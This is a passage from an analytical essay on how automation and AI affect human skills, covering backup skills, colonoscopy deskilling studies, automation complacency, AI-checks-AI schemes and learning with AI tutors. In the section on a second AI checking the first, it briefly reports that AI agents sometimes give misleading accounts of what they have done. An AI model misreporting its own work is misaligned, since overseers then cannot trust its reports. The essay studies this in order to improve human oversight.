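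According to FlightGlobal, the BEA also attributed the pilot's excessive movements to surprise at the autopilot disconnecting, and said the lack of training made the problem worse. Pilots in a simulator usually expect something to go wrong, so even those who do well there may react worse on a quiet night flight.

### When reliability makes up for lost skill

If a machine fails less often, people can afford to be somewhat worse at taking over. A simple formula shows how much worse. Suppose the machine fails with probability *p* each time someone uses it. A person then recovers the situation with probability *s*, and otherwise there is a loss of size *L*. The expected loss per use is:

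*p(1 − s)L*

| Situation | *p* | *s* | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original machine, practised people | 1/1,000 | 0.9 | *L*/10,000 |
| Better machine, rusty people | 1/2,000 | 0.5 | *L*/4,000 |
| Much better machine, no skill left | 1/10,000 | 0 | *L*/10,000 |
| Much better machine, practised people | 1/10,000 | 0.9 | *L*/100,000 |

In the second row, the machine fails half as often as in the first, but the expected loss is 2.5 times as high because people fail to recover from half of the failures instead of a tenth. In the third row, nobody can take over, but the machine is ten times as reliable as in the first, so the expected loss is no higher than it was there.

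The better people were at taking over from a machine, the more reliable it must become to make up for the loss of their skill. If they used to recover from 90 percent of its failures and can now recover from none, it must fail a tenth as often. If they used to recover from 99 percent, it must fail a hundredth as often.

A backup can still be useful when the old level of safety has been matched. In the last row, practised people would still prevent 90 percent of the remaining loss. A backup is worth *psL* per use, the loss it can be expected to prevent, and it stops being worthwhile when keeping people in practice costs more than that. If *L* is $10 million and *s* is 0.9, the backup is worth $900 per use when the machine fails once in 10,000 uses, but 90 cents when it fails once in 10 million.

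This limits how far Bainbridge's final irony applies. She is right that when failures are rare, people need deliberate training because their work no longer gives them practice. But if failures become rare enough, the training is no longer worthwhile. Failures would have to be much rarer to justify dropping it for a passenger aircraft than for a household budget.

An owner may also find it hard to tell when a machine has reached that point. If the failure rate is constant, the machine must run about 30,000 times without failing before the owner can be 95 percent confident that it fails less than once in 10,000 uses. Past failures may be a poor guide to *s*, because engineers tend to fix the faults they understand, and the failures that remain may be harder for people to handle.

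The formula also treats each failure separately. Suppose 1,000 hospitals use dosing programs that each fail on one day in 1,000, and ten specialists can each help one hospital a day. If the programs fail independently, then on average one hospital a day needs help. The chance that more than ten need it on the same day is about one in 100 million, so the specialists can help practically every hospital whose program fails.

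Now suppose that all the hospitals use the same program, and it fails everywhere at once on one day in 1,000. Each hospital's program is as reliable as before, and the average is still one failure a day, but on the day it fails, the ten specialists can help only 10 hospitals, leaving 990 without anyone. The harm per hospital may also be greater, because patients can't go to another hospital where the program still works.

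### Keeping a skill in reserve

A reserve skill is an ability that people seldom use but need when the machine fails. The number of people who must have it depends partly on how quickly they have to act. A specialist on the ground can't take the controls of a stalling aircraft, so every crew needs the skill. The crew of a ship that loses satellite navigation in mid-ocean usually has more time, so one officer on board who can navigate without it may be enough.

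Some systems don't need people who can take over when the machine fails. Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown where stopping the process is simple and cheap. Where a failure would cause damage within seconds, only an automatic response is fast enough. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences would be unacceptable, she says they should not build the system. When a failure develops more slowly, people can gain time with responses they have practised until they can do them without thinking.

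Simulators let operators practise without danger. Bainbridge says a very basic simulator can teach how a process generally behaves, but learning to react quickly and accurately takes a realistic one. No simulator can reproduce a fault nobody has thought of, so she recommends also teaching general strategies for solving problems. Casner and colleagues found some support for her concern. Pilots who said they practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings in their airline training did no better than the others, perhaps because the training covered only a few familiar failures.

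Drills can at least fill known gaps. In 2011 the BEA recommended mandatory training in manual flying at high altitude, The Independent reported. The UK CAA's guidance in *AMC1 ORO.FC.120&130* now includes it, along with training for unreliable airspeed readings.

People can also keep a skill by using it regularly at work. Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the process by hand for a short period each shift. She knew of one plant where the operators switched to manual at night unless a manager was present. Haslbeck and Hoermann suggest letting long-haul pilots fly some short-haul routes.

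Practice has to exercise the skill people will need. Casner and colleagues think steering by hand while following the flight director probably doesn't keep pilots good at reading the basic instruments, and it doesn't require them to navigate without the computer. Practice on real flights also carries some risk. Pilots told Ebbatson they faced a "catch 22", because turning off the automation increased their workload and the danger of straying off course, but leaving it on let their skills decay.

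An organisation can rely on a few specialists when there is time to call on them. Navies once relied on celestial navigation, finding a ship's position from the sun and stars. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching it in 2006 and resumed in 2015, according to the US Navy. The Academy was worried about cyber-attacks on electronic navigation. "There's no backup," Ryan Rogers, one of its instructors, says in Laursen (2015), *U.S. Navy Midshipmen Returning to the Sextant*.

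A backup skill can be useful even if it is much worse than the machine. In Military Times' *Naval Academy reinstates celestial navigation* (2015), Rogers estimates that a skilled navigator can find a ship's position to within 1.5 miles, while GPS is accurate to within feet. An error of 1.5 miles matters little in mid-ocean but could wreck a ship near rocks.

The Academy's students, however, receive only three hours of instruction in celestial navigation, as part of a wider navigation course. Ocean Navigator points out that this does not cover the core work of a celestial navigator. Three hours may teach officers that the method exists and how it works in principle, but it won't prepare them to use it in an emergency. For that, the Navy would need some people who have much more training and practise often enough to keep the skill.

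### Who pays for the reserve

Keeping people in practice is expensive, especially when they do work that the machine would do better. In *Managing the Human Fallback*, Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026) use a mathematical model to work out when a firm would pay for it. The firm plans over two periods and decides how much work to give a worker who is less productive than its AI system. Giving the worker more work lowers output now but builds skill that the firm may need when the system fails.

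A simplified example with invented numbers shows the trade-off between practice and output. Suppose the AI system completes 90 percent of tasks correctly and the worker 50 percent. If the firm gives the worker a tenth of the tasks for practice, it completes about 4 fewer tasks correctly in every 100. If the practice raises the worker's score to 70 percent and the system is down 5 percent of the time, the firm later completes only 1 more task correctly in every 100. The improvement would have to last about four times as long as the practice period to make up for the loss.

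In the model, a firm whose workers can't leave gives the most practice to the least skilled, because they have the most to learn. Workers who can move between firms prefer jobs that build valuable skills, so a firm may use practice to attract them. It may then give the most practice to its more skilled workers, even if they are still worse than the AI system. But if workers give little weight to skill-building when choosing jobs, the firm invests less in practice than it would if they couldn't leave, since other employers may get the benefit.

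Singh and colleagues assume that people learn best alongside a system that mostly works but sometimes fails. Under that assumption, the firm can offer the most practice when reliability is moderate, so a more reliable system doesn't always lead it to offer less.

These results come from a model, and nobody has yet shown that firms behave this way. The firm in the model also considers only its own returns. If patients or passengers bear much of the harm from a failure, a firm may pay for less practice than they would want, which is a good reason for regulators to require drills.

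Danaher objects that preparing for a rare disconnection may waste effort. The formula supports him when both the chance of failure and the possible loss are small, as with his household budget. He could also take a few weeks to relearn budgeting if his bank's software disappeared. But he was discussing the total loss of a network of devices, and people may have to take over after much smaller failures. On Air France 447, the engines and controls still worked when the autopilot disconnected and the crew had to fly manually.

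## Skills needed to check the machine's work

An autopilot sets off an alarm when it disconnects, but a dosing program that reads pounds as kilograms keeps running, and its wrong doses look like right ones. The second condition of the argument from need addresses such errors by requiring that the machine do the task at least as well as people did and that someone catch its errors. If catching them takes the same skill as doing the task, people who lose that skill can no longer check the machine's work.

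### When checking takes the same skill as doing

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. Most people need a while to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to make 8,051, but checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication, which a calculator can do. Someone who has forgotten how to factorise numbers can do this check just as well as before. Computer-checked mathematical proofs are similar, since a program can verify every step of a proof that was very hard to find.

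Other checks require doing the task again. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to look for polyps, growths on the lining, some of which can turn into cancer. Detection software draws a box on the screen around each suspected polyp. If the box surrounds a bubble, the doctor can see the mistake by looking at that spot. But if the software misses a polyp, the doctor can find it only by searching the whole lining, as if there were no software. Similarly, a lawyer using an AI system for legal research can look up every case it cites, but to notice that an important case is missing, she must know the law or repeat the search.

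Automated checks often cover only part of what could go wrong. For example, programmers write tests that run a program on sample inputs and compare the results with the right answers. These tests catch only the faults somebody thought to test for. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes research on experienced developers who supervised AI coding agents, which carry out programming tasks in many steps. The developers tended to assume that code was correct if it passed its tests.

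Appiah expects skill to move from producing work to appraising it, though he warns that "collaboration presupposes competence". He cites a 2024 study in which programmers with an AI assistant spent less time writing code and more time assessing it. The study does not show whether people who stop writing code stay good at assessing it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* distinguishes knowing what you want from being able to tell whether you got it, and argues that the ability to tell is the one likely to fade without practice.

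### The colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence that professionals get worse at spotting things for themselves comes from Poland. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four centres, who averaged 27.6 years of experience and had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres installed detection software, which switched on and off automatically on different days as part of a randomised trial. The doctors therefore still did many colonoscopies without AI, and the researchers compared these with colonoscopies from the three months before installation. They excluded each centre's first 100 examinations after installation, to give the doctors time to get used to the software.

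Before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of examinations (226 of 795). Afterwards, in examinations without AI, they found at least one in 22.4 percent (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for the patients' age and sex made little difference.

Later accounts sometimes get the study's design wrong. The centres had not withdrawn the AI, and all 19 doctors were experienced. But *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a 2025 editorial in the journal Endoscopy, describes a decline after the AI was withdrawn, especially among less experienced doctors.

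The study's design makes skill atrophy an unlikely explanation. These doctors did only about 18 percent fewer unaided examinations in the later period than in the earlier one, which seems too small a drop to undo decades of experience in three months. They more likely searched differently or less carefully. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. They cite an eye-tracking experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopies with AI. Doctors used to the AI drawing a box around possible polyps may keep waiting for one when the AI is off. Inattention is no better for patients than a real loss of skill, but doctors might recover from it faster.

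There are also reasons to doubt that the AI caused the drop. The researchers had no comparison group of centres without AI. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have hurried, and the researchers had no record of how long each examination took. The new patients may also have had fewer adenomas to find. For more than a third of all patients, the researchers did not know the reason for the examination.

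*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* also objects that the number of advanced adenomas per examination did not fall. That is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. But the doctors found only about 50 advanced adenomas in the first period and 40 in the second, so the study could have missed even a large change.

The drop was also uneven across doctors and centres. The detection rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 percent among the five female doctors. Among the 14 men it fell from 25.2 to 22.4 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Rates fell most at the centres where they had started highest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this may be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high scores to be followed by more ordinary ones. Regression could explain why rates fell more at some centres than others, but it would explain the decline at all four only if the earlier months had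 been unusually good at every centre.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter to the journal that published the study, interpret the result as "skill reallocation". Doctors who can rely on AI to spot polyps may pay more attention to exposing hidden parts of the bowel or deciding how to treat what they find. That is possible, but the Polish researchers did not measure any of these things, so their data can't show that the attention went anywhere useful. van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals measure performance with and without AI separately and schedule regular work with the AI off. Measuring both is sensible. But the Polish doctors already worked without AI in nearly half of their examinations, and their unaided detection rate fell anyway. In their reply to the letters, the Polish researchers describe their study as "hypothesis-generating".

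### Follow-up studies in Norway and Japan

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
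|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while it was on. Neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than before. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline may be a temporary effect that disappears once doctors stop using AI altogether.

The Norwegian results have other possible explanations. The AI did not help the experienced doctors find more polyps, so they may never have relied on it. The inexperienced doctors gained about 17 months of experience between the first and last phases, which could hide a loss. Three of them also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The experienced doctors' results are compatible with a modest decline, but not with one as large as the Polish study estimated. However, the two studies counted different kinds of polyp.

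A Japanese study is closer to the Polish one, because its doctors worked both with and without AI over the same period. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, analysed 4,712 patients at a hospital that had installed AI in half of its examination rooms. Over three years, detection without AI did not decline, and doctors who had been good at finding adenomas before the AI was installed stayed good at it. This is reassuring, but the study covered only one hospital, and the research team included developers of the AI system.

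*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the same data, reports that doctors found significantly more large adenomas, and more than twice as many invasive cancers, in the rooms without AI. The letter suggests that AI draws doctors' attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. But the study was observational, so the patients in the rooms without AI may have had more cancer to begin with.

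The Polish decline is therefore unconfirmed. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and Norwegian studies, said in Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026) that more studies are needed to confirm the effect.

### Whether doctors and AI do better together

Appiah's case for judging doctors and AI together rests on pooled data that appear to come from an analysis of 28 randomised trials with 23,861 participants. According to the review article *Colorectal Cancer*, AI raised detection by 20 percent and cut the share of adenomas that doctors missed by 55 percent. *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* describes a separate analysis of 44 trials, in which detection rose from 36.7 to 44.7 percent.

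The Polish doctors' unaided rate of finding adenomas fell from 28.4 percent before they had AI to 22.4 percent, a relative drop of 21 percent. Appiah gives this as a fall of six percentage points, which makes it look small beside the 20 percent rise. Raising 22.4 percent by 20 percent brings it to only 26.9 percent, still below the original rate. When the doctors used AI, they found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations. That is also below the original rate, though the difference could be due to chance.

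To test Appiah's claim, researchers would have to compare doctors using AI now with doctors before AI arrived. The trials instead compare examinations with and without AI over the same period. Budzyń and colleagues point out that if using AI makes doctors worse when they work without it, part of the apparent benefit comes from a weaker comparison group.

Appiah also assumes that finding more adenomas means missing fewer cancers. Patients of doctors with higher detection rates are generally less likely to develop bowel cancer later. But many of the extra adenomas found with AI are very small, and ACP Gastroenterology's *AI-assisted colonoscopy does not improve detection of advanced neoplasias* (2024) reports that pooled trials found no difference in detection of advanced growths. In another pooled analysis, *Use of artificial intelligence improves colonoscopy performance in adenoma detection*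 (2025), doctors using AI removed harmless growths 39 percent more often. No randomised trial has yet shown that AI reduces bowel cancer or deaths from it, according to the 2026 review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*.

Breast screening supports Appiah better. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez 2026) reviews a Swedish trial that assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the standard group, with 44 percent less reading work. Cancers that came to light between screening rounds were no more common, so the AI-supported readers do not seem to have found more trivial cancers while missing more dangerous ones. Even if the radiologists became somewhat worse at reading scans unaided over the same period, patients would still have benefited as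 long as the AI kept running.

### Why people stop checking

Automation complacency, the tendency to watch a machine less closely because it usually works, can affect people whose skill is intact. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes an experiment in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80 percent to between 20 and 45 percent. Even experienced radiologists were misled, though less than others. In another experiment, recruiters with a high-quality AI system read résumés less carefully and made worse choices than recruiters with a deliberately poorer one.

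People who supervise AI agents face a similar problem when an agent repeatedly asks permission to continue. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying attention to what they are approving. The agent also produces plans, messages and results faster than anyone can read them, so even a careful supervisor may fall behind.

In 2025, researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University surveyed 319 knowledge workers about 936 occasions on which they had used generative AI at work. The more confidence workers had in the AI, the less critical thinking they said they did.

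This survey relies on self-reports, so it can't show that AI damages thinking, though people often cite it as evidence of that. The researchers did not test anyone without AI, so the survey has no measure of lost skill. It also can't show whether the less critical workers let more mistakes through. They may have trusted the AI most on easy tasks, where it was usually right and checking was a waste of time. People are also poor judges of how AI affects their own work. In a trial with 16 experienced programmers, AI tools from early 2025 made them 19 percent slower, yet they believed the tools had made them 20 percent faster.

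In three experiments with 1,372 participants, Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave (2026) asked people to solve reasoning puzzles and let them consult an AI assistant. The researchers had secretly set the assistant to give right answers to some puzzles and wrong answers to others. In the first experiment, compared with a group without AI, people were right about 25 percentage points more often when the assistant was right and about 15 points less often when it was wrong. Access to the assistant also made them more confident, even when its answers were wrong. Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting the AI's answer with little scrutiny. Paying participants for correct answers and giving them feedback did not eliminate it.

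Puzzles of this type are easy to check. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The tempting answer for the ball, 10 cents, is wrong because the bat would then cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. So people may skip a check even when it takes a few seconds and they have the skill to do it. The experiments were short and little was at stake, so they can't show how professionals liable for their mistakes would behave, or whether surrender leads to atrophy over time. Warnings may not be enough to prevent surrender, since Sánchez describes a trial in which wrong advice from a model misled physicians trained in AI literacy.

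### When a human check adds anything

A reviewer can make a machine's work worse by changing answers that were right. Let *a* be the share of the machine's answers that are right, *c* the share of wrong answers that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of right answers that the reviewer spoils. The share of right answers after the review is:

*a(1 − f) + (1 − a)c*

Human review improves on the machine's accuracy, *a*, only if *c/f* is greater than *a/(1 − a)*, where *c* is the chance that the reviewer corrects a wrong answer and *f* is the chance that the reviewer spoils a right one. If the machine is right 90 percent of the time, the reviewer must be more than nine times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. If it is right 99 percent of the time, the ratio must be more than 99.

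| Machine alone (*a*) | Wrong answers corrected (*c*) | Right answers spoiled (*f*) | After review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 5% | 77% |
| 90% | 50% | 5% | 90.5% |
| 90% | 30% | 5% | 88.5% |
| 99% | 50% | 5% | 94.6% |

The second and third rows show how losing skill can turn a slightly useful check into a harmful one. In the last row the reviewer is as good as in the second, but the machine has improved so much that the review does more harm than good. The formula treats all mistakes as equally bad, but often they aren't. A pharmacist who queries ten correct prescriptions to catch one lethal dose has probably done a good job, especially if each unnecessary query takes a minute and doesn't change the prescription.

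Experiments show much the same pattern. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 results from 106 experiments on people working with AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports that, on average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat people alone by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Most of the experiments used older, simpler AI systems, and their results varied widely, so these averages may not apply to current models.

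Appiah gives two examples of people working with AI. People were better than AI at telling apart similar species of birds in photographs, and the two together did better than either alone. AI was better at spotting fake hotel reviews, and people made it less accurate by second-guessing it. People who knew the birds seemed to know when to trust their own judgment. If that is right, losing the skill would also make them worse at deciding when to overrule the machine.

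Experts can also misjudge when to trust a machine. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) describes a study in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance. The radiologists often overrode the AI when it was confident, and gave up their own better judgements when it was uncertain. In a randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, physicians with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76 percent on written diagnostic cases, and those without it scored 74 percent. The model alone scored 92 percent.

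Nori and colleagues (2025) found a wider gap when they tested a Microsoft diagnostic system on 304 unusually hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports that the system was right in 80 to 85.5 percent of them, while 21 physicians averaged 20 percent. The physicians were generalists who could not use search engines or consult colleagues, so the gap in ordinary practice is probably smaller. If the system were right in 80 percent of cases and its mistakes were unrelated to the physicians', the physician would be right and the system wrong in about 4 cases out of 100, and the reverse would be true in about 64. To improve on the system, physicians would have to distinguish those 4 cases from the 64. There may be even fewer than 4, because the cases the system gets wrong are probably harder for physicians too.

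This limits how far the second condition can justify keeping a skill. If physicians could never have caught most of the system's errors, their checking will get only a little worse as their diagnostic skill fades. Patients may still be better off with the system, since it makes far fewer errors than physicians do. But in practice, physicians also examine patients and decide which facts to record, and a system that starts from a wrong fact may reach a wrong diagnosis. Physicians may need to keep those skills even if they stop reviewing diagnoses.

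In other professional work, people and AI have been more evenly matched. OpenAI's GDPval benchmark (2025) consists of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, and experienced professionals grade the results without knowing who produced them. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports that the best model of 2025 did at least as well as the human experts in just under half of the tasks. Its work was worse than the experts' in slightly more than half, so a professional who can recognise and repair a poor result adds a great deal. Newer models may need less repair, since performance on the benchmark roughly tripled between the 2024 and 2025 models.

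### Having a second AI do the checking

If people check an AI's work badly, a second AI might check it instead. The second AI doesn't get bored and can read everything the first produces. This should work well where a wrong answer is easy to recognise. For harder questions, researchers have tried having two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a judge who knows less than they do. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports that in one study such debates raised judges' accuracy from 60 to 88 percent when the debaters had information the judges lacked. In other settings the gains were smaller or absent.

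The main weakness is that the two systems may make the same mistakes. If an AI system gets 10 percent of its answers wrong and a second system catches 90 percent of those errors, only 1 percent of all answers are wrong and uncaught. But suppose 40 percent of the errors come from something both systems learned, such as an outdated medical guideline, and the second system never catches those. If it catches 90 percent of the rest, 4.6 percent of all answers are wrong and uncaught. Adding a third system with the same blind spot and the same skill reduces this only to about 4.1 percent, and adding more can't bring it below 4 percent. On these shared errors, all the systems will agree on the wrong answer, which may make it look more reliable than it is.

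Systems built by different companies may have learned from much of the same text, so they may make the same mistakes. A different kind of check, such as running the code or weighing the patient again, is less likely to share the error. The checker also needs the original evidence. Mitchell and colleagues warn that agents sometimes give misleading accounts of what they have done, so a second AI that reads only the first one's report may repeat its mistakes.

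A human reviewer is useful if their mistakes differ from the AI's. Someone much less accurate than the AI can still catch errors that every AI system misses. But people who see the AI's answer first tend to agree with it, so reviewers should form their own view before looking. They also need enough skill for that view to be worth comparing with the AI's.

An organisation can test its checkers, human or AI, by planting known errors in the work and counting how many they catch. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* recommends this for human reviewers. But somebody has to know that the planted errors are errors, and the test reveals little about faults nobody thought to plant. Skilled people can look for those faults by checking a random sample of the machine's real work. If one answer in 1,000 is wrong, they have to check about 3,000 answers to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one mistake.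 Checking only the answers on which two AI systems disagree would save most of that effort, but it would miss every error the systems share.

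## Skills that are never learned

Most people who check AI systems today learned their trades before those systems existed, but their successors will have to learn alongside machines that can already do much of the work. Never-skilling would break the third condition of the argument from need if a machine took over the easier tasks that lead up to a skill people still need.

### Work that is also practice

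Suppose new lawyers at a property firm used to spend their first year reading leases and marking unusual clauses. An AI system now does this faster and misses less, so the firm no longer needs their notes. But the partners who negotiate leases know which clauses cause trouble because they once read hundreds of leases themselves, and new lawyers won't get that experience if the AI system does the reading.

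Some junior tasks, such as photocopying leases, don't teach skills that people need later. Even when a task does, something else may teach the skill better. Twenty leases chosen by a good teacher might teach more than 200 that happened to come in. So the third condition fails only if people still need the later skill and nothing else teaches it as well as the lost task did.

Help with a task can improve the work while reducing learning. Psychologists distinguish performance, which is how well someone does during practice, from learning, which is what they can still do afterwards. If a pupil learns to solve equations by trying steps and finding out which ones fail, a tool that supplies the steps will improve their worksheet but not their score on a later test. Other help removes only effort that teaches nothing, such as deciphering a badly printed question. A teacher has to test the pupil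 without help to tell which kind of help they had.

### A chatbot and a tutor in a Turkish high school

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) studied nearly 1,000 high-school students in about fifty mathematics classes at a school in Turkey. Each class had four 90-minute sessions in the autumn of 2023. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students worked through practice problems, and then they took an exam on similar problems without books or laptops. Both the practice and the exam counted towards their grades.

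The researchers assigned the classes to three groups, which differed only in the help students had during practice. The control group had textbooks and notes. The second group also had a chatbot based on the language model GPT-4, much like the ordinary ChatGPT. The third had a tutor based on the same model, instructed to give hints but never the full solution. Teachers had given the tutor the right answers and a list of common mistakes.

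On the practice problems, the chatbot group scored 48 percent higher than the control group, and the tutor group scored 127 percent higher. On the exam, the chatbot group scored 17 percent lower than the control group, while the tutor group did about as well as the control group. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives the marks behind these percentages. The table shows them out of 100. The marks for the chatbot and tutor groups are the control group's averages plus the estimated effects.

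| Help during practice | Practice problems | Exam without help |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes only | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Unrestricted chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Guided tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

The 17 percent is therefore a loss of about 5 marks out of 100, or a fifth of a standard deviation, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 1 to 10 marks.

When the researchers asked the chatbot for the answers to the practice problems, it was right only 51 percent of the time. Its mistakes lowered students' practice marks, but the researchers found no evidence that its errors in reasoning carried over to the matching exam problems. Students most often just asked it for the answer, and the researchers conclude that students were copying its answers. This hardly changed over the four sessions.

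The students with the chatbot did not realize they had learned less, and those with the tutor wrongly believed it had improved their exam results.

The exam came straight after the practice, so the experiment can't show what students remembered weeks later. It also doesn't show that anyone lost an ability they already had. The chatbot group probably learned less from the practice than their schoolmates did. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *OECD warns AI boosts grades but not lasting learning*, the OECD uses the same experiment to illustrate a warning about AI and lasting learning, so the warning doesn't independently confirm the result.

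It might not matter if students are worse at problems that an AI system can solve for them. But Hamsa Bastani, one of the researchers, told Knowledge at Wharton that people who use these tools as a crutch won't build the fundamental skills they need to use them effectively later. This is the third condition applied to school mathematics. It is plausible, but the experiment did not test it, because the researchers did not check whether the students with lower exam marks were also worse at spotting the chatbot's mistakes.

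*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks that included mathematics and reading comprehension. AI help improved their results at first, but afterwards they did worse without it and were more likely to give up. If the drop in persistence lasts, it could matter more than the lower scores, because people who give up sooner will also learn less from later exercises.

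### Programmers learning something new

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a smaller experiment with 52 programmers. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using Trio, a library of ready-made code that helps a program do several things at once. None of them had used Trio before. Half had access to an AI assistant that could write complete, correct solutions. All 52 then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

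The AI group averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the other group 67 percent, according to Anthropic, the AI company whose fellowship programme supported the research. The paper reports a difference of 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. The gap in scores was widest on questions about debugging (finding and diagnosing faults), a skill programmers need to check code written by AI.

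Shen and Tamkin think the programmers without AI learned more because they made more mistakes. They typically ran into three errors, compared with one for those who used AI. Some of these errors were mistyped names, but fixing others required understanding how Trio works.

The researchers also watched recordings of the AI group and identified six ways of using the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | Programmers | Average quiz score | Average time |
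|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly had it check or fix their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

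The 12 programmers in the first three rows averaged about 69 percent, as good as the group without AI. But they chose these methods themselves, so they may have been keener or more able to begin with, and the highest score comes from only two people. Typing out the AI's code by hand instead of pasting it made no notable difference to quiz scores, so slowing people down is apparently not enough if they still don't have to think.

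Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years. Evidently, experienced people can miss out on a new skill too. The programmers knew a quiz was coming, but the researchers had told them to work as fast as they could. The programmers also had less reason to learn Trio than if their jobs had required it, and they took the quiz within minutes of finishing.

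### Learners who did better with AI

In the autumn of 2023, Gregory Kestin and Kelly Miller compared an AI tutor with classroom teaching among 194 students in a Harvard physics course. One group had a lesson in class while the other worked through a parallel lesson at home with the tutor, and the following week they swapped. Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024) reports that students learned about twice as much with the tutor. Their average test score was 4.4 after the AI lesson and 3.6 after the class.

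The class was a demanding comparison because its students worked on problems together, guided by an instructor, instead of sitting through a lecture. Unlike an ordinary chatbot, the tutor had detailed instructions from Kestin and Miller for each lesson. KQED, a Californian public broadcaster, reports that it encouraged students to try a problem before it revealed the answer. But these are preliminary results from two lessons, so they don't show how much the students had learned by the end of the course.

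The Harvard and Turkish results are compatible. The Harvard tutor introduced new material, while the Turkish chatbot helped students with exercises on a topic their teacher had just reviewed. An AI system could explain a subject well and still reduce what students learn from the exercises that follow.

Other experiments show that AI can also help people learn from exercises. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, a study with 274 participants, people who received help written by ChatGPT on mathematics problems made learning gains of 17 percent, compared with under 2 percent for those without help. *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction* pooled four studies of simulated surgery with 268 participants. Experts rated the technique of participants taught by an AI tutor slightly higher than that of participants taught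 by a human, though the reviewers had low certainty in this result. An AI tutor can't easily do a surgical exercise for the trainee, who still has to handle the instruments.

### What customer-service workers kept

The best workplace evidence comes from a study of customer-support agents whose AI assistant suggested replies while they chatted with customers. The assistant helped the newest and least skilled agents most. *The Economics of Generative AI*, from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that agents who had been using the assistant continued to outperform those who had never had it, even during software outages. This suggests that they had learned from the assistant and weren't only relying on its suggestions. Their advantage was larger if they had used it for longer and if they had followed its suggestions more closely.

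That last finding is hard to reconcile with the view that copying prevents learning. I think the agents learned because they copied replies they could use again. Another customer will probably have the same trouble logging in, so a good reply is what the agent needs to remember, whereas the answer "x = 4" doesn't help a student solve the next equation. The agents also ignored most of the suggestions, so they had to judge which were worth using. Tsipursky (2026), in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, adds that they could see from customers' reactions whether a reply had worked.

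The outages are weaker evidence than a planned experiment, and the study covered only one firm. The agents who followed the assistant most closely may also have been quicker learners. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a large randomised experiment at the online retailer Alibaba, again found that the lowest-rated agents gained most in customer ratings, while the best agents' ratings fell. But it left long-term learning and deskilling for future work.

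### What separates the two groups of results

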